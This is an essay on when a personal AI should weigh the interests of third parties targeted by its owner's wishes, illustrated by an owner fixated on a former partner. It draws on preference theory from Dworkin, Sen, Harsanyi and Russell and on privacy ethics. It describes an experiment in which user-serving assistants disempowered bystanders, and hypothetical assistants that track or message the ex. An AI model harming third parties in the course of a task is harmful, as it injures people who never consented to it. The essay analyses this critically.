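# When an owner's preferences target other people: whose interests a personal AI should weigh

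## How a personal AI learns to attend to one person

A personal AI is software that learns what one particular person wants and acts on it. Recommendation feeds do a crude version of this. The assistants that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others now offer also remember past conversations, read their user's email and photographs if the user allows it, and carry out tasks unsupervised. Most of what people want from such a system concerns their own lives, like a cheaper flight or a tidier inbox. But sometimes a user wants something that involves another person, such as to look at an old friend's pictures, know where a teenage daughter is, or get a former partner to reply. That other person never installed the software. When should the AI stop serving its user for that person's sake?

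The owner is the person the AI serves and learns from. (Lawyers and researchers often say "principal", as Li and Shi do in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026).) The target is the specific other person whom the owner's wish concerns, and a targeted preference is a wish that the AI can satisfy only by seeing, tracking, depicting or reaching that person. The developer builds the AI, decides what it learns from, and has interests of its own. In October 2026 Sattelberg reported, in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, that Google would use this data to target ads for people who turn on Personal Intelligence, the feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on their other Google apps. A developer may receive the target's data too. Privacy International notes in *Are AI assistants built for us or to exploit us?* that what leaves a phone for a company's servers may include "data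 about other people that exists on your phone".

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites Gabriel and Keeling, who divide the parties differently, into the AI system, the user, the developer and society. The target would presumably fall under "society", which is an awkward fit because the target is one identifiable person rather than everyone.

An owner can direct attention at a target in three ways: by looking at photos of the target, by monitoring where the target is or what the target is doing, and by sending messages to the target's phone.

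### Tom's photo library

Suppose Tom keeps ten years of pictures in an app whose assistant chooses which ones to show him each morning. Tom never rates anything, so the assistant goes by how long he looks at each picture. This is common practice because people seldom say what they like. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) cites a joke-sharing app whose users voted on about 2 of every 100 items they opened. The researchers who studied the app used viewing time instead. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) describes a live recommender that weights clicks by viewing time.

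Tom gives most pictures about 3 seconds. He gives 9 seconds to any picture of Mara, a former partner. The assistant predicts his viewing time like this:

$$\text{predicted seconds} = 3 + w \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is 1 if Mara is in the photo and 0 if not, and $w$ is a weight that starts at 0. After each view of a photo with Mara in it, the assistant adjusts the weight by a tenth of its mistake:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + 0.1 \times (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})$$

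The first time, it predicts 3 seconds, Tom looks for 9, the error is 6, and $w$ rises to 0.60. Then it continues:

| View of Mara | Predicted (s) | Actual (s) | Error (s) | $w$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 9 | 6.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 9 | 5.40 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 4.14 | 9 | 4.86 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 6.68 | 9 | 2.32 | 3.91 |
| 20 | 8.19 | 9 | 0.81 | 5.27 |

Each view closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after $n$ views $w = 6(1 - 0.9^n)$, which tends to 6. At that point the prediction is 9 seconds and there is nothing left to correct. If the app puts the photos with the longest predicted viewing time first, Mara is at the front of the queue after a single view, since 3.6 is more than 3. (Real systems have vastly more weights than this and no engineer writes one called "Mara". Software that groups faces, plus a model that learns from viewing time, can get to the same place.)

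The rule doesn't take Mara's welfare into account, because its only inputs are whether she is in the picture and how many seconds Tom looked. Mara might have parted from Tom on good terms and not mind any of this, or she might have left because he frightened her and have asked him to delete everything. In both cases, $w$ goes 0, 0.60, 1.14, 1.63.

Learning about Tom faster or in more detail doesn't protect the frightened Mara any better. Raising the step from 0.1 to 0.5 brings $w$ to 5.25 in three views instead of 1.63, and adding the time of day and the music Tom has on may improve the predictions again. A cleverer system might also pick up facts about Mara, for instance by reading the email in which she asked Tom to stop. But under this objective, the email matters only so far as it helps to predict how long Tom will look. If reading it makes him stare for 12 seconds, $w$ goes up.

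Even engineers' sensible corrections tend to be for the user's sake. The recommender in *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* normalises viewing time so that very long reads don't dominate. The aim is for users to have a better experience "rather than be stuck in our system". This would help Tom somewhat if he were losing his mornings to the album, but it would help Mara only by accident.

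Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) ran the closest matching experiment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They put a simulated user, bystander and assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant only for the user's benefit. They measured the bystander's "empowerment", which is roughly how much the bystander's own moves affect the state three steps later (formally, the mutual information between the bystander's actions and that state). The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if this quantity, added up over a run, is lower than it would be with an assistant acting at random.

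The assistant harmed the bystander in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on its abilities and its objective. The 96% rate came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and used its ability to freeze the bystander for three timesteps. With the same ability, an assistant that maximised the user's general control over the future did harm in only 27% of layouts. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and the assistant's objective had no term for the bystander.

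These are toy worlds, and even in them a more capable assistant wasn't always worse for other people. Under one objective, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant gained the ability to move any box on the grid. The results support only the weaker claim that an assistant whose objective has no term for the bystander may or may not hurt them, depending on how that objective plays out. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, the bystander gained in 52% and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user's reward dropped significantly, which leaves the problem of how to weigh the two people's interests.

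Mara's case also differs from the bystander's in a way that makes her position worse. The bystander on the grid is only in the way, and may be unaffected if the user's route lies elsewhere. But Mara is what Tom wants, so each time the assistant gets better at serving this wish, it gets closer to her.

### From looking to locating to writing

The photo album is the mildest of the three channels. If Tom only looks, Mara may never find out. But *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (2024) notes that sensitive material left on a former partner's devices can cause anxiety or fear, because the former partner might leak or misuse it.

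In a second version of the example, Tom's assistant can read his other accounts, and each evening it reports where Mara has been. It may not need anything on Mara's phone to do this. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) lists group photos, shared locations, group chats and calendar entries among the everyday records that describe several people at once, some of whom never agreed to the sharing, and notes that one person's location can reveal another's. The learning rule is almost the same. It uses seconds spent on the report instead of seconds spent on the photo, and the weight on Mara rises as before.

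In the third version, the assistant writes to Mara or drafts messages for Tom to send. If it learns from which drafts Tom sends, the objective still leaves Mara out. If it learns instead from which messages get a reply, Mara's behaviour counts, but only as a measure of success, so a message that worries her into answering scores the same as one she is glad to get.

Contact also changes what the assistant has to take on trust. *TrustMI* (2026) studies how far assistants trust their users. One of its categories covers requests whose consequences "land on a specific other person" when the assistant has only the user's account of that person. Another covers text that the user will send immediately and unchanged. A note to Mara would usually fall under both. Mara also resembles what Li and Shi call a counterparty only at this stage. A counterparty is someone the AI talks to on its principal's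 behalf and whose interests may conflict with the principal's. A counterparty can at least answer back, whereas in the first two channels Mara has no conversation in which to object.

Existing assistants already have the parts to do this. One is memory, the facts an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal histories to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika for *FORGETMENOT*, then questioned them about what they had kept. The assistants stored family and relationship details along with demographic and health information, and the memory that users could inspect showed about 20% less than the assistants held. Tom wouldn't have to ask his assistant to remember Mara, either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users and found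 that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) puts the figure at 95% of 7,051 entries.

A personal AI can also learn from connected accounts. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Gemini uses email, contacts, calendars and photos to form insights about "you, your relationships, and people in your world", and, depending on the user's settings, infers from Google Photos how the user is related to the people pictured.

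Assistants also have tools, which let them act. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that runs jobs on a schedule or in response to events, and that drafts and answers email. In September 2026, 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out Google Photos control* reported that Spark could also search a photo library by subject, place and date, and build albums on a recurring schedule. One sample request in that article is for a collage of the user's best food photos every weekend, and Tom's request would differ from it by one word.

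Google does not describe Spark as a way to follow other people's movements, and it says Spark has safeguards meant to recognise and decline some harmful tasks. Spark also asks its owner for confirmation before it sends an email or shares an album.

### Misreading Tom, and reading Tom correctly

Many of the mistakes personal AI makes are simple misreadings. Woodward (2026), writing for Google in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of Gemini seeing hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course and concluding that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays. Woodward also warns that Gemini may struggle with "relationship changes, like divorces". *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a brief for comments, and the assistant fails to grasp that only the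 in-house team should see it.

Many such mistakes involve former partners. In *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 19 people about upsetting encounters with content about an ex that algorithms had shown them. The Conversation's *Even after blocking an ex on Facebook, the platform promotes painful reminders* describes one participant who was hurt when Facebook resurfaced an old beach holiday photo, even though the ex wasn't in it.

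The TikTok feed described in The New York Times' *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken* is a less clear case. It detects that a user is heartbroken and shows them more videos about heartbreak, which the bioethicist Jodi Halpern says in the article can make recovery harder. The user is the one who loses out, but it's arguable whether the feed has misread them, since it accurately predicts what they watch but selects videos that don't do them good.

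Tom's 9 seconds could be a case of this kind. Perhaps he lingers because the pictures hurt, and he would be grateful never to see another. Then $w = 6$ accurately reflects how long he looks but is wrong as a measure of what he wants. Asking him, or giving him a button that hides Mara, would correct the error.

But perhaps Tom presses the other button. He says he wants more of Mara, and on reflection he still does. The assistant has then read him correctly, and any harm from here on falls on Mara. A rough test for telling the two situations apart is whether the complaint would go away if the AI knew exactly what its owner wanted and did it. It would go away for the golf photos, the lawyer's brief and the beach holiday, but it would get worse in the case where Mara left in fear. Only in that second situation do the owner and the target really conflict, and somebody has to decide whose interests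 count and for how much.

Measures of how well an AI serves its owner won't capture this. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) counts a personal agent as successful if it places the order its user would have placed, discloses nothing unnecessary, gets consent where the user wants to give it, stays within its authority and reports honestly. The consent required is the user's. That's reasonable for the benchmark's booking and cancellation tasks, but Tom's assistant could meet similar conditions every evening while telling him where Mara had been.

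If we treat the second situation as another case of the first, in which the assistant has misread its owner, Mara is protected only if Tom, on reflection, wouldn't want to frighten her. Many people in Tom's position wouldn't want to, and an assistant that asked whether Mara would be glad of the message would be doing them a favour, and perhaps showing a better sort of loyalty. But this approach fails when Tom has thought about it and doesn't mind frightening her, which is when she most needs protection.

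## Do preferences about other people's lives count?

Suppose Tom's assistant is right that he wants more of Mara. How much weight should it give that wish? Philosophers and economists have argued about a similar question for decades, mostly with governments in mind. If a good policy is one that gives people what they want, does it also have to give them what they want for other people's lives?

Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells Bernard Williams's example of a large majority that can't stand the mere presence of a small minority. If we add up everyone's satisfaction and the majority is big enough, removing the minority comes out as the better policy. People who reject this result can still accept adding up satisfaction but say that the majority's disgust shouldn't be included.

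In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin divided preferences into two kinds. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. An external preference, as BLTC Research's *Preference* puts it, is "about what other people do or get". In Dworkin's example, a white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is personal, or because he holds black people in contempt, which is external. Dworkin thought utilitarians, who judge policies by how far they satisfy everyone's preferences, should count only the personal ones.

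Targeted preferences differ from external preferences. A preference is external if it is about how someone else's life goes, while whether it is targeted depends on what an AI would have to do to satisfy it.

### Four wishes

| The owner wants | Personal or external | Targeted? | Ill will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a friend to recover from surgery | external | no | no |
| to see photos of a child | personal | yes | usually not |
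| to know where an ex is | personal | yes | sometimes |
| an ex to be lonely | external | only if the AI is to bring it about | yes |

The friend can recover without the AI's involvement, and if she does, the owner has what he wanted. His wish is external because it concerns her health, not his own.

A grandmother who wants this week's pictures of her grandson has a personal preference, because she is the one who enjoys them. Hardly anyone would object if an assistant fetched them for her, but nearly everyone would object if it fetched them for a stranger who wanted to look at the boy, even though the stranger's preference would also be personal.

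The wish to know where an ex is also counts as personal, since the owner wants the information for himself. Both a woman trying to avoid a violent ex and a man who plans to turn up at his ex's door may want it. Only the wish for an ex to be lonely looks like the kind of preference Dworkin was worried about.

So if a personal AI ignored external preferences and served personal ones, it would ignore both the kind wish about the friend and the nasty one about the ex's loneliness. It would still serve both requests that involve using software on someone else.

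Redrawing the line does not clearly give a better result. Chang notes that Dworkin never says what counts as a "good". If satisfaction itself is a good, then even an owner's wish that an ex be lonely is personal, because the owner would enjoy the ex's loneliness. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have had something narrower in mind, perhaps the sensory or physical experiences of the person who has the preference. But on that reading, wanting to look at a picture of Mara is about as personal as a preference can be.

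I think the trouble is that Dworkin's examples involve people competing for scarce things, like places at a law school, whereas Mara isn't competing with Tom for anything. The good he wants to enjoy is her, or at least the sight of her, and it isn't clear how to classify that if we divide goods into those for oneself and those for others.

The division can even work against Mara. Her wish that Tom stop looking at her pictures is about what Tom does, so on a strict reading it is external and doesn't count. Counting it would require explaining what Mara herself loses when he looks, which is a question about privacy and consent.

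### Extra votes

Dworkin excluded external preferences because he thought they give some people an extra vote, which he called "double counting". Suppose Ann and Ben want the last flat in a building equally badly. Carl doesn't want it, but he likes Ann. If Carl's preference counts, Ben loses the flat because someone with no stake in it likes Ann.

Dworkin's critics thought this begged the question. H.L.A. Hart replied that ignoring Carl's preference looks more like undercounting, and Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Dworkin later explained that "double counting" was only a summary of his argument. He argued that utilitarians add up preferences because everyone's wishes deserve equal weight. A Nazi's wish that Jewish people's preferences count for less contradicts this, so a utilitarian can't treat it as one more taste to satisfy.

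Chang thinks calling this a contradiction goes too far. A utilitarian could believe that the Nazi is wrong, try to talk him out of his view, and still count his wish for as long as he has it. But such a utilitarian becomes partly a "political pollster" who sacrifices some people's interests to theories he himself thinks are false. Chang ultimately keeps Dworkin's exclusion, arguing that an observer who cared equally about everyone would refuse to count an interest based on unequal concern.

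Chang argues that discounting these preferences, instead of excluding them, only changes how many bigots it takes to outweigh the people they target. The same problem arises when many people have preferences about one famous person. Suppose a million fans would each gain 1 unit from knowing where a singer sleeps, and the singer would lose 5,000. Even if we count each fan's gain at a hundredth of its size, the fans' total gain is 10,000 units, which still exceeds the singer's loss.

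This is a good argument against contempt, but it doesn't obviously apply to Tom, because wanting to see Mara's face doesn't imply that she matters less than he does.

### Two readers and one book

Even preferences with no contempt in them can cause trouble, as Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed with two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One of the men is a prude and the other is lewd. At most one of them will read the book, so there are three possible outcomes:

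- $p$: the prude reads it
- $l$: the lewd man reads it
- $n$: nobody reads it

The prude would most like nobody to read the book ($n$). If somebody has to, he would rather read it himself ($p$) than have the lewd man read it ($l$), because he thinks it would corrupt the lewd man. So he ranks the outcomes $n > p > l$. The lewd man hates to see a good book go unread, but he would rather the prude read it than read it himself, because the thought of the prude having to read it amuses him. He ranks the outcomes $p > l > n$.

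Now suppose we accept two principles. People should decide for themselves what they read. And if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher. (Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.) Then:

1. The only difference between $p$ and $n$ is whether the prude reads. That's up to him, and he would rather not, so $n > p$.
2. The only difference between $l$ and $n$ is whether the lewd man reads. That's up to him, and he would like to, so $l > n$.
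3. Both men prefer $p$ to $l$, so $p > l$.

Together these give $p > l > n > p$, so whichever outcome we pick, another one beats it. If the prude reads, we have overruled him about his own reading. If nobody reads, we have overruled the lewd man about his own reading. If the lewd man reads, we have ignored a preference they share. Sen's theorem generalises this by showing that no social choice rule can accept every possible set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

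The trouble comes from step 3, where the two men agree only because each has a view about the other's reading. Suppose we remove those views. The prude now cares only that he doesn't read the book himself, so he is indifferent between $l$ and $n$ and prefers both to $p$. The lewd man cares only that he does read it, so he puts $l$ first and is indifferent between the other two. The cycle is gone, and $l$, where the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, is at least as good as any other option for both of them.

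Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold as a universal rule. The introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) makes the point with a similar pair of readers. A man may want a woman not to read a book more than he wants not to read it himself, but the stronger desire can still matter less morally because it concerns her reading. Chang keeps both principles by letting people waive their rights, so if the prude and the lewd man both prefer that the prude read the book, they can make a deal.

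Sen and Chang disagree about what to do when everyone wants the same thing. That disagreement doesn't affect Tom and Mara's case, because he wants to know where she is and she doesn't want him to know. Under either approach, if her whereabouts are hers to disclose, she decides whether to share them, however much he would like to know. But this argument works only if we know whose business each matter is, which is harder to settle for a holiday photo that Tom took and Mara is in than for reading a book.

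### Harsanyi and Goodin on what to leave out

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude less than Dworkin did. His argument, in a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, goes roughly like this:

1. What is good for a person depends, in the end, on that person's own wants. Harsanyi calls this "preference autonomy".
2. The wants that matter are the person's "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Preferences that come from mistakes, or from strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice, don't qualify.
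3. Our reason for helping other people get what they want is general goodwill and human sympathy.
4. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another "out of sheer sadism, ill will, or malice".
5. So we should give no weight to sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are among someone's true preferences.

Harsanyi adds that a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community. His spiteful wishes are excluded, but his other wishes count as much as anyone's.

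Premise 4 carries most of the weight. It seems right to me, and one can accept it without deciding whether sadistic pleasure is good for the sadist. Perhaps it is. The point is that nobody else has to supply it. On this version, love and friendship stay in the sum. (According to Chang, Harsanyi later changed his mind and came round to excluding all external preferences, even altruistic ones.)

In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter that goes back to a 1986 essay, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) argues that we can exclude some preferences and still base morality on preferences. If we know only how satisfied each person is, we can't tell a hungry man's meal from a sadist's treat. The usual remedy is to bring in rights from outside. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too early, because people's reasons for wanting things are also information about their preferences. And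 if we make decisions by adding up everyone's preferences because we respect everyone, that respect also gives us a reason to reject preferences that show no respect for others.

He distinguishes input filters, which exclude certain preferences from the count, from output filters, which rule out certain results whatever the preferences were. Most rights work as output filters.

In Tom's photo app, an input filter would hold $w$, the weight on Mara, at zero. The app would still predict that he would look at her pictures for 3 seconds, so they would come up about as often as any others. An output filter would keep them off his screen even if the app predicted that he would look for an hour. The input filter only stops the app from feeding his fixation, and doesn't give Mara what she wants if she has asked him to delete everything.

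Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* already suggests an input filter for AI training, which would remove human feedback that could select for spite. The proposal aims to stop the AI itself from becoming spiteful, but developers could use the same method on an owner's spite if they could recognise it in the data.

### Love, grief and suffering

Any such filter raises the worry of who decides what goes on the list. In a personal AI, it would presumably be the developer. Harsanyi admits that he has no complete theory of which interests are legitimate, and says that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward. His own list already causes problems because it includes resentment, so the filter would exclude preferences that come from a woman's resentment of the man who beat her.

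Part of the answer is that the filter removes particular preferences, not the people who hold them. The woman's wish to be safe from the man is personal and keeps its full weight, so her assistant can still help her avoid him or report him. The filter excludes only her bare wish that he suffer. Goodin's test is also whether a preference respects other people, not whether the developer finds it distasteful. The filter could still be abused, but including every preference is also a decision, because it weighs Tom's spite on the same scale as Mara's fear.

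Another objection is that Dworkin's broader exclusion would leave out much of most people's lives, because love and grief are largely about other people. Chang cites Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's example of an opera singer who sings mainly for the pleasure of pleasing an audience. If we ignored that pleasure and looked only at her pay, she would apparently be better off not singing, and a planner who took Dworkin's theory literally would have a reason to stop her.

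Dworkin's defenders can argue that a friend's recovery already counts through the friend's own wish to get well, so excluding other people's wishes for it only prevents double counting. That works for the friend, but not for a widow who wants someone to look after her husband's grave, because he is dead and has no wish of his own to count. Chang's answer is better because it excludes other-regarding preferences only when they would be imposed on someone else. The singer may sing and the widow may tend the grave, because these are choices about their own lives.

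Either way, Dworkin was thinking about governments, which have to be fair to everyone at once. A personal assistant that refused to send flowers to a sick friend because the wish was external would be useless, and fairness to strangers wouldn't require it to refuse. So I don't think we can apply his rule directly, but a narrower version is useful. When the owner's wish conflicts with the target's interests, the owner's feelings about how her life should go shouldn't add weight to his side.

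A third complaint is that people suffer from frustrated preferences whether or not a theory counts them. If Tom lies awake because he can't find out where Mara is, his distress is real. J.J.C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's, and that we dislike sadism because of the harm sadists do. R.M. Hare thought no filter was needed because, in real life, the victim's suffering would practically always outweigh the sadist's pleasure. Chang replies that hatred doesn't have to be extraordinarily intense to outweigh the victims' suffering if enough people share the hatred and there are few enough victims.

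Williams went further and suggested that some pains shouldn't count at all, if people have them only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. That seems too harsh for heartbreak. The economist James Mirrlees, whom Sen and Williams quote, would ignore some effects on a person who "could just decide not to be" unhappy about what someone else reads. But Tom probably can't just decide to get over Mara. More plausibly, his misery counts fully as a reason to help him, and there are ways to do that other than giving him Mara. His assistant can keep him company or suggest that he call a friend, neither of which requires anything from her.

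### A robot that adds up Tom and Mara

Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives a version of all this for machines. He asks us to imagine a world of two people in which each person's utility is their own wellbeing plus some weight times the other's. The weight is positive if they care about the other person, zero if they are selfish, and negative if they are happier when the other does badly. Russell calls the negative case "negative altruism". If $t$ and $m$ are Tom's and Mara's own wellbeing, then

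$$U_{\text{Tom}} = t + c_T\, m \qquad U_{\text{Mara}} = m + c_M\, t$$

where $c_T$ is how much Tom cares about Mara and $c_M$ is how much she cares about him. Russell has the robot maximise the sum of the two utilities, which is

$$(1 + c_M)\,t + (1 + c_T)\,m$$

So Mara's wellbeing doesn't have a fixed weight of 1. Its weight is $1 + c_T$, which depends on how Tom feels about her.

Suppose the robot can either stay silent, which leaves Tom at 5 and Mara at 8, or send Mara a hurtful message from Tom, which puts Tom at 8 and Mara at 4. Let $c_M$ be 0 for now.

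| Tom's weight on Mara, $c_T$ | Sum if silent | Sum if it sends | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 14 | stays silent |
| 0 | 13 | 12 | stays silent |
| −0.5 | 9 | 10 | sends |
| −1.5 | 1 | 6 | sends |

The message lowers Mara's wellbeing by 4 in every row. Only Tom's feelings about her change, and the robot sends the message once $c_T$ falls below −0.25. In the bottom row, her wellbeing has a weight of −0.5, so the robot would hurt her even if Tom gained nothing else from it.

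Following Harsanyi, Russell thinks designers can reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" and give little or no weight to sadism and malice. He put it more bluntly in slides for a talk, posted on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), where he wrote, "Zero out negative-altruism preferences". If we replace any negative $c_T$ with 0, the bottom two rows become 13 against 12, and the robot stays silent.

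Russell is less sure about envy and pride, which work roughly like sadism. If Tom enjoys being better off than Mara, anything that makes her worse off makes him happier. Russell thinks such feelings are very common. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a Bangladeshi farmer who lost his house and a child in a flood, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost even more.

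Envious preferences are also hard to isolate. Suppose one owner cares about his target with a weight of 0.6 but envies her with a weight of −0.4, while another owner cares with a weight of 0.2 and feels no envy. Both have a net weight of 0.2, so they behave identically. To remove the envy, the robot would have to raise the first owner's weight to 0.6 and leave the second owner's alone, but it can't tell which owner is envious. Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem.

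Zeroing out the negative weights leaves another problem. Suppose Tom is merely selfish, so $c_T$ is 0, but Mara still feels sorry for him and $c_M$ is 0.5. Then silence scores 15.5 and the message scores 16, so the robot sends the message because Mara is kind. Russell notes that his model can leave the nicer person with less wellbeing, and says that this person would be at peace with the result. That's plausible for his example of a parent with a newborn daughter, but much less so for someone who pities an ex and still doesn't want to hear from him. Mara's case gives some support to Dworkin's view that even kind external preferences can distort the sum.

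### The obsessed owner who means well

The filters described so far screen for ill will, but suppose Tom has none. He adores Mara and wants her to be happy, but she is terrified of him. He checks where she is each night to make sure she got home safely, and he writes to her every day because he is sure she is lonely.

A filter for sadism, envy, resentment and malice removes nothing from Tom's devotion to Mara. Strangely, Dworkin's filter removes his considerate wish for her to be happy, because it is external, but keeps his intrusive wish to look at her and know where she is, because it is personal.

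Harsanyi's second premise might help, since an obsession is a strong emotion and Tom has his facts wrong. But, as before, appealing to what Tom would want on reflection protects Mara only if reflection changes his mind. He might have thought about it calmly for a year and concluded that she is afraid of being loved and will thank him one day.

In Russell's model, Tom's affection should protect Mara if the robot knows how the message will affect her. With $c_T$ at 0.5, silence beat the cutting message by more than it did with $c_T$ at 0. But if the robot relies on Tom, who wrongly believes that hearing from him will lift her from 8 to 10, sending scores 23 and silence 17. If Tom held the same false belief but were indifferent to her, the scores would be 18 and 13. His affection widens the margin for sending from 5 to 6 because the model adds half of the 2-point gain he wrongly expects for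 her.

Russell himself has described a limit that doesn't depend on malice. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he says that if someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins every time, which puts an upper bound on how much weight even sincere beliefs of this kind can have. Similarly, *Human Compatible* quotes Harsanyi's sentence about not being obliged to help one person hurt another, but stops before the words about sadism, ill will and malice. The shortened sentence is a different and stronger principle, since it covers anyone who would hurt Mara, whatever his reasons. I think it's the better one for this purpose, though we would then need to know what counts as hurting her.

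It's also doubtful that Tom's devotion is care. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Brian Christian (2025) argues that caring for people involves taking on their goals and accepting them as they are. He uses E.M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine that looks after everybody has strong infants killed because they would never be happy in the life it provides. Tom's case is far milder, but he too wants Mara to be happy in the life he has in mind for her.

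Harsanyi's first premise suggests a better test, which is whether Mara wants what Tom is trying to give her. If what is good for a person depends on what that person wants, Tom's theory about what would make Mara happy doesn't override her own wants. An assistant applying this test would give less weight to whether Tom is kind or cruel. It would stop the loving daily messages, but it might well send a curt note from an ex who can't stand her, asking where to pay the £200 they owe her.

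## What the target has at stake: privacy, consent and photos

An assistant that asks whether Mara wants what Tom is trying to give her will stop the daily messages, because she dreads them. The question is less useful for the photo album. Mara doesn't know that Tom's assistant puts photos of her at the front of the queue each morning, so she has no wish about it.

Here her preferences differ from her interests, which are whatever makes her life go better or worse, whether or not she knows about it. People have an interest in strangers not being able to find their address from a snapshot, even if they don't know this is possible. A person can also have a preference with no interest behind it. Mara might want Tom to stop playing the records they used to listen to together, but it's hard to see what she loses when he plays one.

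### If Mara never finds out

Gerald Foos, who owned a motel in the Denver area, spent decades secretly watching his guests, according to Gay Talese's book about him. Boonin (2017), a philosopher, reports that Foos repeatedly called this "harmless" because the guests didn't know. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Something harms a person only if it makes her experience worse.
2. Watching that she never discovers, and that leads to nothing else, doesn't change her experience.
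3. So it doesn't harm her.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner came close to this view in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008). He imagined a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country once saw secret nude photographs of her that no longer exist. Posner thought this hadn't harmed her "in any practical sense". Her distress at finding out is a harm, but he compared it to nightmares after a horror film.

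If the distress of finding out is the only thing wrong with the album, Tom's assistant can protect Mara by hiding it better, and anyone who tells her about it is the one who hurts her. Most people would reject that conclusion, but they still need to say which premise is false.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, rejected the view that what people don't know can't harm them. If it were true, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as they stayed polite to his face. He thought that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal was already bad for us.

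Someone on Posner's side could answer that the distress is just a fact about human psychology and doesn't reveal any earlier misfortune. But the fear from a nightmare about a film fades once we remember that it was only a film, whereas if Mara learned that Tom had been following her movements for five years, it wouldn't comfort her to hear that she hadn't noticed. Nagel's account explains this difference better, but that doesn't prove him right, since people may have learned to fear watchers because watchers often cause trouble.

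"Harm" also has a narrower meaning. The political theorist Tunick uses Joel Feinberg's definition, on which A harms B if A acts culpably, without B's consent, and sets back an interest that B has a right to. Someone whose love isn't returned may suffer terribly, but nobody has harmed him, because he had no right to be loved. So Mara doesn't harm Tom by staying away. The definition is less help in deciding whether Tom harms Mara by looking, because we would first have to know whether she has a right that he not look. We therefore can't argue that she has no such right because he does her no harm.

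Tunick gives two examples in which someone seems to lose something without being harmed in this sense. In one, somebody secretly films him in an embarrassing situation and posts the video under a pseudonym, but nobody watches it. In the other, the police have a device that detects only an illegal substance, and does so from a distance, so innocent people never notice that the police have searched them. He thinks both take something of value from the person, but it isn't obvious what.

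### Autonomy and risk

One interest the target may have at stake is autonomy. Stanley Benn argued in 1971 that secretly watching a person fails to respect her even when it does no harm, because she makes choices based on a false picture of her situation. Suppose Mara rents a flat near Tom's office because she believes he doesn't know where she lives. If his assistant reports her movements to him every evening, her choice rests on a false belief, which Tom maintains by keeping the reports secret. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, add that people manage their relationships by controlling who has information about them. Mara gave her address to her sister but not to Tom, as part of ending things with him.

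But people often act on false beliefs about each other. A man can be secretly in love with a colleague who would sit elsewhere if she knew, and he doesn't violate her autonomy by keeping quiet. It's also unclear which of Mara's choices Tom interferes with by looking at an old beach photo. The argument from autonomy is a strong objection to tracking someone but a fairly weak one to looking at their photos.

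*Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* (2021) defends the view that an action that doesn't at first violate a right to privacy can come to violate it by going on for longer. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that it can't, so the right doesn't protect people from gawking or stalking. The first view is more plausible, at least for tracking, because one sighting shows Tom where Mara was on Tuesday, while a year of sightings lets him predict where she will be next Tuesday.

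The other candidate is risk. Suppose, to make up a number, that a secret file on a target has a 2% chance each year of leaking or of prompting its owner to turn up at her door. The chance that this happens at least once in ten years is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

A developer with a million owners like Tom should expect about 20,000 such incidents in the first year, even if Tom is confident that he is among the other 82%. The developer therefore can't set its policy as if every file will stay secret.

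Philosophy Now's *Surveillance Ethics* makes a similar point about scale. Jesper Ryberg gave the example of old Mrs Aremac, who harms nobody by watching the street from her window all day, and argued that a camera in the same place would be equally harmless. The article replies that a camera is part of a system of millions, and that we would also worry about six million old ladies who kept logs and reported to the authorities.

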